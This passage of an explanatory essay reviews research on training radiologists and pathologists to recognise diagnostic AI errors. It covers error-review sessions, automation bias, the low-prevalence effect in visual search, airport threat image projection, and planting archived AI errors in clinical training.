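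This is weak evidence against error sessions, because the radiologists never learned which cases the AI got wrong. A radiologist might learn that overruling the AI had usually been a mistake, but not what those mistakes looked like. The order of work changed at the same time as the feedback, and there was no comparison group. The study does suggest that a scorecard is a poor substitute for going through the cases.

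It also shows that some radiologists need practice at accepting AI advice. In the first round, they initially disagreed with the AI 181 times. The AI was right in 109 of these disagreements, but the radiologists switched to its answer in only 29 of them. The radiologists were right in the other 72 and kept their answer in 64. Showing this group only AI errors would have reinforced their more common mistake, which was rejecting correct advice.

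### What pathologists want to know first

For *Hello AI* (2019), Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists (doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples) before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists said that before they started using an AI, they would want to know about the system as a whole, including its strengths, its limitations and what its designers had built it to do.

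*Artificial Intelligence Assistance Significantly Improves Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies by Pathologists* (2020) adds that pathologists can benefit from knowing whether an AI tends to grade tumours too high or too low. A pathologist who knew that a system graded too high could check its high grades more carefully and worry less about its low ones. The pathologists in the paper's experiment had no training phase, and the paper suggests that one might have improved their results further.

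Interviews can't show that such information helps people catch errors. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes a follow-up project that turned the idea into introductory materials, and reports that they affected how pathologists used an AI. This change is encouraging, but it could mean that the pathologists got better at telling the AI's correct answers from its errors, or just that they trusted it more or less overall. An error session could test this by giving half the trainees a page on the system's tendencies before the first case.

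### Why trainees need to learn the answer

Without the reveal, a session could teach trainees to make the AI's mistakes themselves. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, ran three experiments in which people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. A simulated AI gave the right answer for every mixture except a 40/60 split, which it always got wrong. People could see the correct answer in the 40/60 pictures if they looked carefully.

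In the third experiment, 197 online volunteers classified 40 pictures with the AI and 40 without it. Half began with the AI. The table shows how often they misclassified the pictures with the 40/60 split.

| Order | First 40 pictures | Next 40 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| With AI, then without | 37% | 33% |
| Without AI, then with | 7% | 37% |

The volunteers who began with the AI kept making its error after it was removed. In the second experiment, their error rate fell from 35% to 18% once the AI was gone, but people who had never had the AI made the same error only 5% of the time. Some pictures had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer. People who had used the AI were also more likely to put these in the category it had wrongly given to the 40/60 pictures.

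Knowing that the AI made mistakes wasn't enough to prevent this. In the third experiment, 80.7% of participants said they had noticed errors in its recommendations. Practicing without the AI first wasn't enough either. Participants who began alone made few errors until they saw the AI's recommendations, and then made as many as the other participants. Both findings are evidence against ending a session before the reveal, even if trainees have first read every case alone and suspect that some of the outputs were wrong.

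Vicente and Matute did not test whether telling people the right answer would have corrected their lingering errors. Some of those errors may also have come from people taking time to start looking carefully again after relying on the AI. The task was far simpler than reading a scan, and a radiologist with years of experience presumably has firmer habits than someone who learned the rule a few minutes earlier.

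Medical students can't rely on their own doubt in place of a reveal, according to the randomised trial *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026). The trial split 111 students who had not yet begun their main clinical rotations into three equal groups. All answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group had no help, another saw correct AI explanations, and the third saw AI explanations that were plausible but wrong. Solan (2026) reports the results in a news article.

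| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (3-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Wrong answers that matched the one the misleading explanation supported | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Both kinds of explanation made students more confident. Those who read misleading explanations were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so a student who left at that point would have had no reason to check their answers.

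The lack of any gain from correct explanations is harder to interpret. Misleading explanations led students to the intended wrong option in about 64% of all answers (70% of the 91% that were wrong), yet students with correct explanations chose the right option only 23% of the time. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed to an answer less clearly than the misleading ones, because equally clear ones should have helped a lot. The questions were also very hard for these students, who scored about as well as they would have by guessing among four or five options.

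If the finding holds, a trainer who simply reads out the correct explanation during the discussion step may also achieve little. It might be better to have residents search for the cue themselves before the trainer explains it. Teng and colleagues did not test this, because their students saw the explanations before answering rather than afterwards.

In the editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) contrast the trial with a survey of 372 senior medical students who used AI under supervision for a year. Students who engaged more with AI later reported greater AI literacy, and those who reported greater literacy also tended to score higher on critical thinking. They suggest that supervision may explain the difference between the two studies. That would support having a teacher lead the discussion, but the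 students in the survey rated themselves.

More experienced doctors may be harder to mislead with a fluent explanation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which wrong AI explanations lowered laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21% but didn't change physicians'. But specialists in the mammography experiments still followed wrong AI output, so experienced doctors need the reveal too.

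*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* tested a procedure meant to help practising physicians judge how far to trust an AI's list of possible diagnoses. Physicians who used the procedure overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%, and their own diagnoses were no more accurate than those of physicians who had not used it. The paper suggests that this may be partly because nobody told them they were trusting the AI too much.

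### Choosing the cases

A random sample of scans would contain too few errors for a training session. If the software errs on 5% of scans, a random set of 20 will contain one error on average, and more than a third of sets will contain none (0.95^20 is 0.36). Finding ten errors would take about 200 scans, or ten hours at three minutes each. The trainer therefore has to add error cases, which will make the software look much less accurate than it is.

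This distorts trainees' scores as well as their impressions. Suppose the software is wrong on 10 of the 20 scans, and a resident rejects eight of the wrong outputs and three of the right ones. The resident has made 15 correct decisions out of 20, which sounds respectable. But if the software were wrong on only 5% of scans and the resident rejected wrong and right outputs at the same rates, the resident would catch 40 errors in every 1,000 scans and needlessly reject 285 correct outputs, or about seven for each error caught. A trainer could give residents this ratio along with their score.

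Residents should also hear the software's real error rate before they start and again at the end. The wording may matter. In a similar tissue task, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, told some students that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The first group followed wrong advice less often and picked up less of the AI's bias. In a later experiment, however, people who had been warned still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without it.

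Where the cases come from determines which errors the residents will see.

| Source of cases | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Scans the AI flagged | Disease the AI missed |
| Disagreements between radiologist and AI | Errors that the radiologist made too |
| A library of AI errors | Correct output that clinicians wrongly rejected |
| Biopsies and later scans | Patients who had no further tests |

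Disagreements between radiologists and AI are the easiest cases to collect. The ACR runs a registry, Assess-AI, that detects them, as Hodder notes in another version of the article. Pesapane recommends a simpler method, in which radiologists write one line every time they overrule the AI or it overrules them. After a year, they have a record of where it fails in their own department.

Errors that the radiologist shares with the AI can be common, but they would never enter either record, so trainers can find them only by following up patients. In the first round of the prostate study, the AI was wrong in 184 decisions, and in 112 of them (61%) the radiologists had already reached the same wrong answer on their own. These may be the most dangerous errors, because agreement with the AI gives the radiologist no reason to look again.

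A pathology study shows what a balanced set might contain. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, eight pathologists examined 115 biopsies of the larynx with an AI's help and missed an invasive cancer 35 times. The AI was also wrong in 19 of those misses, which came from only six slides. The screen showed a low confidence score for all six, but the less experienced pathologists had apparently ignored the scores. The slides also had visible peculiarities, such as crushed tissue, a slanted cut or normal tissue lying over the cancer. Trainees could learn to recognise these cues.

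In 15 of the other misses, the AI correctly identified a cancer, usually with high confidence, but the pathologist chose a less serious diagnosis. A library of AI errors would include the six misleading slides but none of these cases, although they account for nearly as many missed cancers as those slides do.

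## How long does the effect last, and can it be renewed?

In the Berlin simulator, students who saw the aid make one false diagnosis checked it more thoroughly for the rest of a two-hour session. Research on searching for rare objects suggests that months of mostly correct output would weaken this effect, and that short bursts of practice could renew it. But such practice often makes people more likely to report a problem without making them better at recognising one. Most of this evidence comes from students, airport screeners and app users.

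### One failure, then 20 correct diagnoses

The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, which included the recall test for looking but not seeing, also tested how long the effect of a failure lasts. All 88 engineering students used the most automated aid. It made only correct diagnoses during their practice, and the researchers warned them to check every diagnosis.

The researchers then randomly assigned the students to four groups of 22. Two groups saw a false diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave either five correct diagnoses over 30 minutes or 20 over two hours, followed by a false one. All the students expected to work for two and a half hours, so they couldn't tell when the end was near. The table shows how many students followed the final false diagnosis.

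| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier false diagnosis | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| False diagnosis at the start | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The overall difference is significant by the researchers' test (p < 0.03), but only just by Fisher's exact test (p = 0.049), which suits small numbers better. The difference also comes almost entirely from the short session. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one person.

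The early failure cut errors by 27 percentage points in the short session and by 4.5 in the long one. The gap between those two figures has a standard error of about 13 points, so the protection may have faded or the gap may be chance. Part of the drop from 27 to 4.5 came from students without an early failure, who made fewer errors after the longer run of correct diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues had expected a longer run to make them more complacent.

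The better evidence that the effect lasted is how much the students checked. Over the two hours, students who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others, a difference of roughly three readings over 20 diagnoses. The difference did not detectably shrink from one half-hour to the next, and the students who checked more did not take detectably longer to respond.

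Trust, by contrast, fell sharply after the early failure, was still low after five correct diagnoses, and then slowly recovered. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the one failure. This figure is rough because the last rating before the second failure came after only 15, when trust was still below that of the other group. The result is promising for trainers because people who regain their trust will use a good aid, and these students regained theirs without giving up their checks.

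However, two hours is much shorter than the months over which clinicians would need to remember a course. Even the one-week gap between training and testing in the process-control experiment is far shorter than that.

### Why rare errors should wear the effect away

Manzey and colleagues describe how checking could decline. Skipping a check saves effort, and nothing bad happens if the aid is usually right, so each skipped check makes the next one easier to skip. Twenty correct diagnoses may be too few for checking to decline this way, but in breast screening, an AI can produce hundreds of correct outputs between misses.

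A related problem in visual search is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

When targets are rare, people's criterion seems to change much more than their discrimination. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which about half the images contained a target with searches in which 1–30% did. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations towards answering that nothing was there. Discrimination did not change significantly (0.13 standard deviations), and professionals were no less affected than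 novices. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

Returning from an error session to ordinary work is a similar change, if we treat the AI's errors as the targets. Half the outputs in the session might be wrong, compared with one in 20 or one in 1,000 at work. Clinicians would then gradually become less ready to reject output, but would keep any skill they had gained at telling wrong output from right. This is only an analogy, because people in these experiments were looking for objects, not judging an aid's answers.

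Some of this drift would be sensible, because the level of suspicion that suits a classroom leads to needless rejections when errors are rare. But people may also drift too far. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, based on millions of searches in a smartphone app about airport screening, reports very poor detection of the rarest items. It gives the medical example of architectural distortion, a possible sign of breast cancer that appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammography cases. The AI's misses in the Norwegian screening data were almost as rare.

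Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Clinicians get much less feedback on the AI's output, so they might drift less than people do in the laboratory. But a clinician who did drift too far would also get little feedback to help them correct it.

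### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of improving the search for rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, detection increased only when they inserted short bursts of images in which targets were common.

In the procedure Chen and Howe describe, participants first searched 300 simulated X-rays of luggage for practice, half of which contained a target. They then received no feedback as they searched 1,000 images, only 2% of which contained a target. Among these, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half with targets, and told participants after each burst image whether they had been right.

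With the bursts, participants missed rare targets at no higher a rate than common ones. They also raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts moved the criterion but did not improve discrimination. The bursts also took a lot of extra work, since participants searched 400 extra images to get better at finding 20 rare targets.

Later results from professionals were more encouraging. Chen and Howe report that bursts also increased d′ among cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer, and among baggage screeners. They suggest bursts improve discrimination only on tasks where rarity had lowered it. In the screeners' test, only the fourth of five sets of bags contained many banned objects. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners' improvement carried over to the fifth set, where banned objects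 were rare again.

It isn't clear how long the effect of a burst lasts. Chen and Howe cite evidence that it wears off within a few dozen images, but Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found a much more durable effect on a task closer to medicine. Over six days, 803 people used a phone app to classify pictures of skin lesions as melanoma (a skin cancer) or harmless moles. Medical students were the largest group. Only 54 participants were doctors, and only one was a dermatologist.

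Each block contained 80 pictures, of which either half or a fifth were melanomas, and participants got feedback either after every picture or not at all. After a block with feedback, they were more inclined to answer "melanoma" in the next block if half the pictures had been melanomas, and less inclined if only a fifth had been. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next one. Participants' ability to tell melanomas from the other pictures (d′) barely changed in any condition.

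The shift was as large in the second half of the next block as in the first half, and it did not detectably fade when hours or days passed between blocks. However, participants chose when to do each block, and about 84% of the second blocks began within a day of the first, so the study can't show what happens over weeks.

If the same applies to AI errors, one session with feedback could affect clinicians for days. But the lasting effect may be a greater readiness to reject output, whether it is right or wrong. A trainer could try to limit this by ending the session with a run of cases with few errors, again giving feedback. Wolfe's results suggest that this would move the criterion for rejecting output back, though he did not test it with AI output.

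### Fictional threats in real luggage

Airports already plant targets in routine work, using a system called threat image projection that adds a stored X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener spots it, the screener is told that it was fictional. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar operators and industrial inspectors.

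Many countries now require the system. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain that it is meant to make threats less rare, give screeners feedback and measure their performance. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who find too few fictional threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

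The system's effect on finding real threats is uncertain. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that did not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and Becker and colleagues note that performance data from the system are classified.

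A high score on planted threats doesn't establish that a screener will find real ones. Screeners at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied found 88% of planted threats. By contrast, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners, though the two figures may reflect very different threats and procedures.

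Planted threats can look artificial. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the airport's images, they judged that 34% contained a visible artefact or an unrealistic scenario. For instance, a weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray, but only 8% of images of bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might learn to look for artefacts instead of threats.

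Becker and colleagues tested the principle in the laboratory with students who looked for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that contained a T and came with feedback. This raised detection in the ordinary displays about as much as a single burst halfway through did. False alarms hardly changed, which Becker and colleagues interpret as better discrimination. But false alarms were too rare to calculate d′ or the criterion, so some change in the criterion could have gone unnoticed.

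In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a later version showed that participants looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted more often. If AI errors work the same way, a hospital that planted only false marks couldn't expect its radiologists to find more of the cancers the AI missed. That would be consistent with the Berlin experiments, in which practice on one kind of failure did not help with another.

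### Could hospitals plant AI errors?

Chen and Howe tested planted targets as a possible procedure for breast screening, but their participants were laboratory volunteers who searched for letters or blurred discs. They modelled the experiment on an Australian programme in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the experimental version, one person read each real image and the time saved was spent on planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

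Compared with double reading, planting cases increased both detection and false alarms, without convincing evidence of a higher d′. Chen and Howe therefore decided against recommending a clinical trial. But double reading is a demanding comparison because a second reader is already a safeguard, and each experiment had only 14 initial readers. These results don't rule out a benefit from adding planted cases to existing checks.

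A hospital that copied the airports exactly would falsify the AI's output on a current patient's scan, by hiding a correct mark or adding a false one. If the correction failed to appear, or a colleague called the radiologist away before it did, the patient could go home with an unreported cancer or have an unnecessary biopsy. Patients who learned that their hospital had deliberately falsified part of their results might reasonably stop trusting it.

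Archived cases would be much safer. The hospital could add old scans to a radiologist's list, along with the AI's original errors on them, and reveal each one as soon as the radiologist had committed to an answer. No current patient's diagnosis would depend on that answer, as long as the software kept these cases out of the medical record. Some of the old scans should be ones the AI got right. Otherwise, a radiologist who recognised an old scan would know the AI was wrong, just as screeners can recognise a fictional gun by its artefacts.

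Scattering a few such cases through the year would probably not make errors feel common. A radiologist might read 5,000 screening examinations a year, including three or four that the AI misses. If the hospital planted one more miss each week, the radiologist would still see a miss in only about 1% of cases. Reaching 10% would take about 550 planted misses a year, plus the correct cases to hide them among.

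Monthly bursts may be more practical. Reviewing forty archived cases a month, half of them errors, would take about eight hours a year at one minute per case. Becker and colleagues found bursts and scattered targets about equally effective, though their students did everything in one sitting. Keeping the bursts separate from the clinical list would also prevent a radiologist from mistaking a real patient's odd result for a test and waiting for the correction.

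Secrecy doesn't seem to be necessary. Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the planted targets, because they thought a clinic could not deceive its radiologists, and the criterion still moved. Staff might resent the exercise if managers used the scores to remove people from duty, as airports do. They might also lose confidence in a good AI after seeing so many of its errors, as people did in the forecasting experiments, so the hospital should tell them the AI's real error rate each time. It should also monitor how many healthy women its radiologists recall, because a burst that only moved the criterion would increase that number.

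### When an update changes the errors

Clinicians can remember everything from a course and still lose the benefit when the AI changes. A developer might retrain the model on new images or change the score at which it marks a region as suspicious. Suppose radiologists have learned that their software is wrong on 20 of every 60 bedside chest X-rays, and an update reduces this to five. If they still double-check all 60, they will review 11 correct outputs for each wrong one, instead of two. The update may also have introduced errors on patients with pacemakers, which the radiologists have not been trained to expect.

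Lessons about an AI's strengths are more dangerous when they go out of date than lessons about its weaknesses. An outdated reassurance could lead a radiologist not to check images on which the software has become unreliable, while an outdated warning wastes time and may lead to some needless rejections of the AI's output. After an update, trainers should therefore withdraw the reassurances first and keep them withdrawn until someone has tested them on the new version.

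An AI's failure patterns can change considerably between versions, as they did on school mathematics between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They may also change when the AI stays the same, as in the X-ray software upgrade that Warren and colleagues cite.

Before an AI update goes live, the hospital could run archived images through the old and new versions and compare the results. It could then remove errors that the new version no longer makes from the teaching set and add any new ones. The archive must include plenty of cases that the old version got right, since only those can reveal a new weakness.

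The comparison would detect large changes more easily than small ones. At the miss rate in the Norwegian data, an archive of 500 confirmed cancers would contain about 47 misses. That many would be enough to detect a doubling of the total, but probably too few to show that the software had become worse on one make of scanner.

Checking habits are more likely to remain useful after an AI update than knowledge of particular failure patterns. A radiologist who searches every unmarked image thoroughly doesn't need to know which cancers the current version tends to miss. If a hospital can't retrain its staff after every update, it may do better to have them practice such checks than to teach them a list of weaknesses that will soon be out of date.
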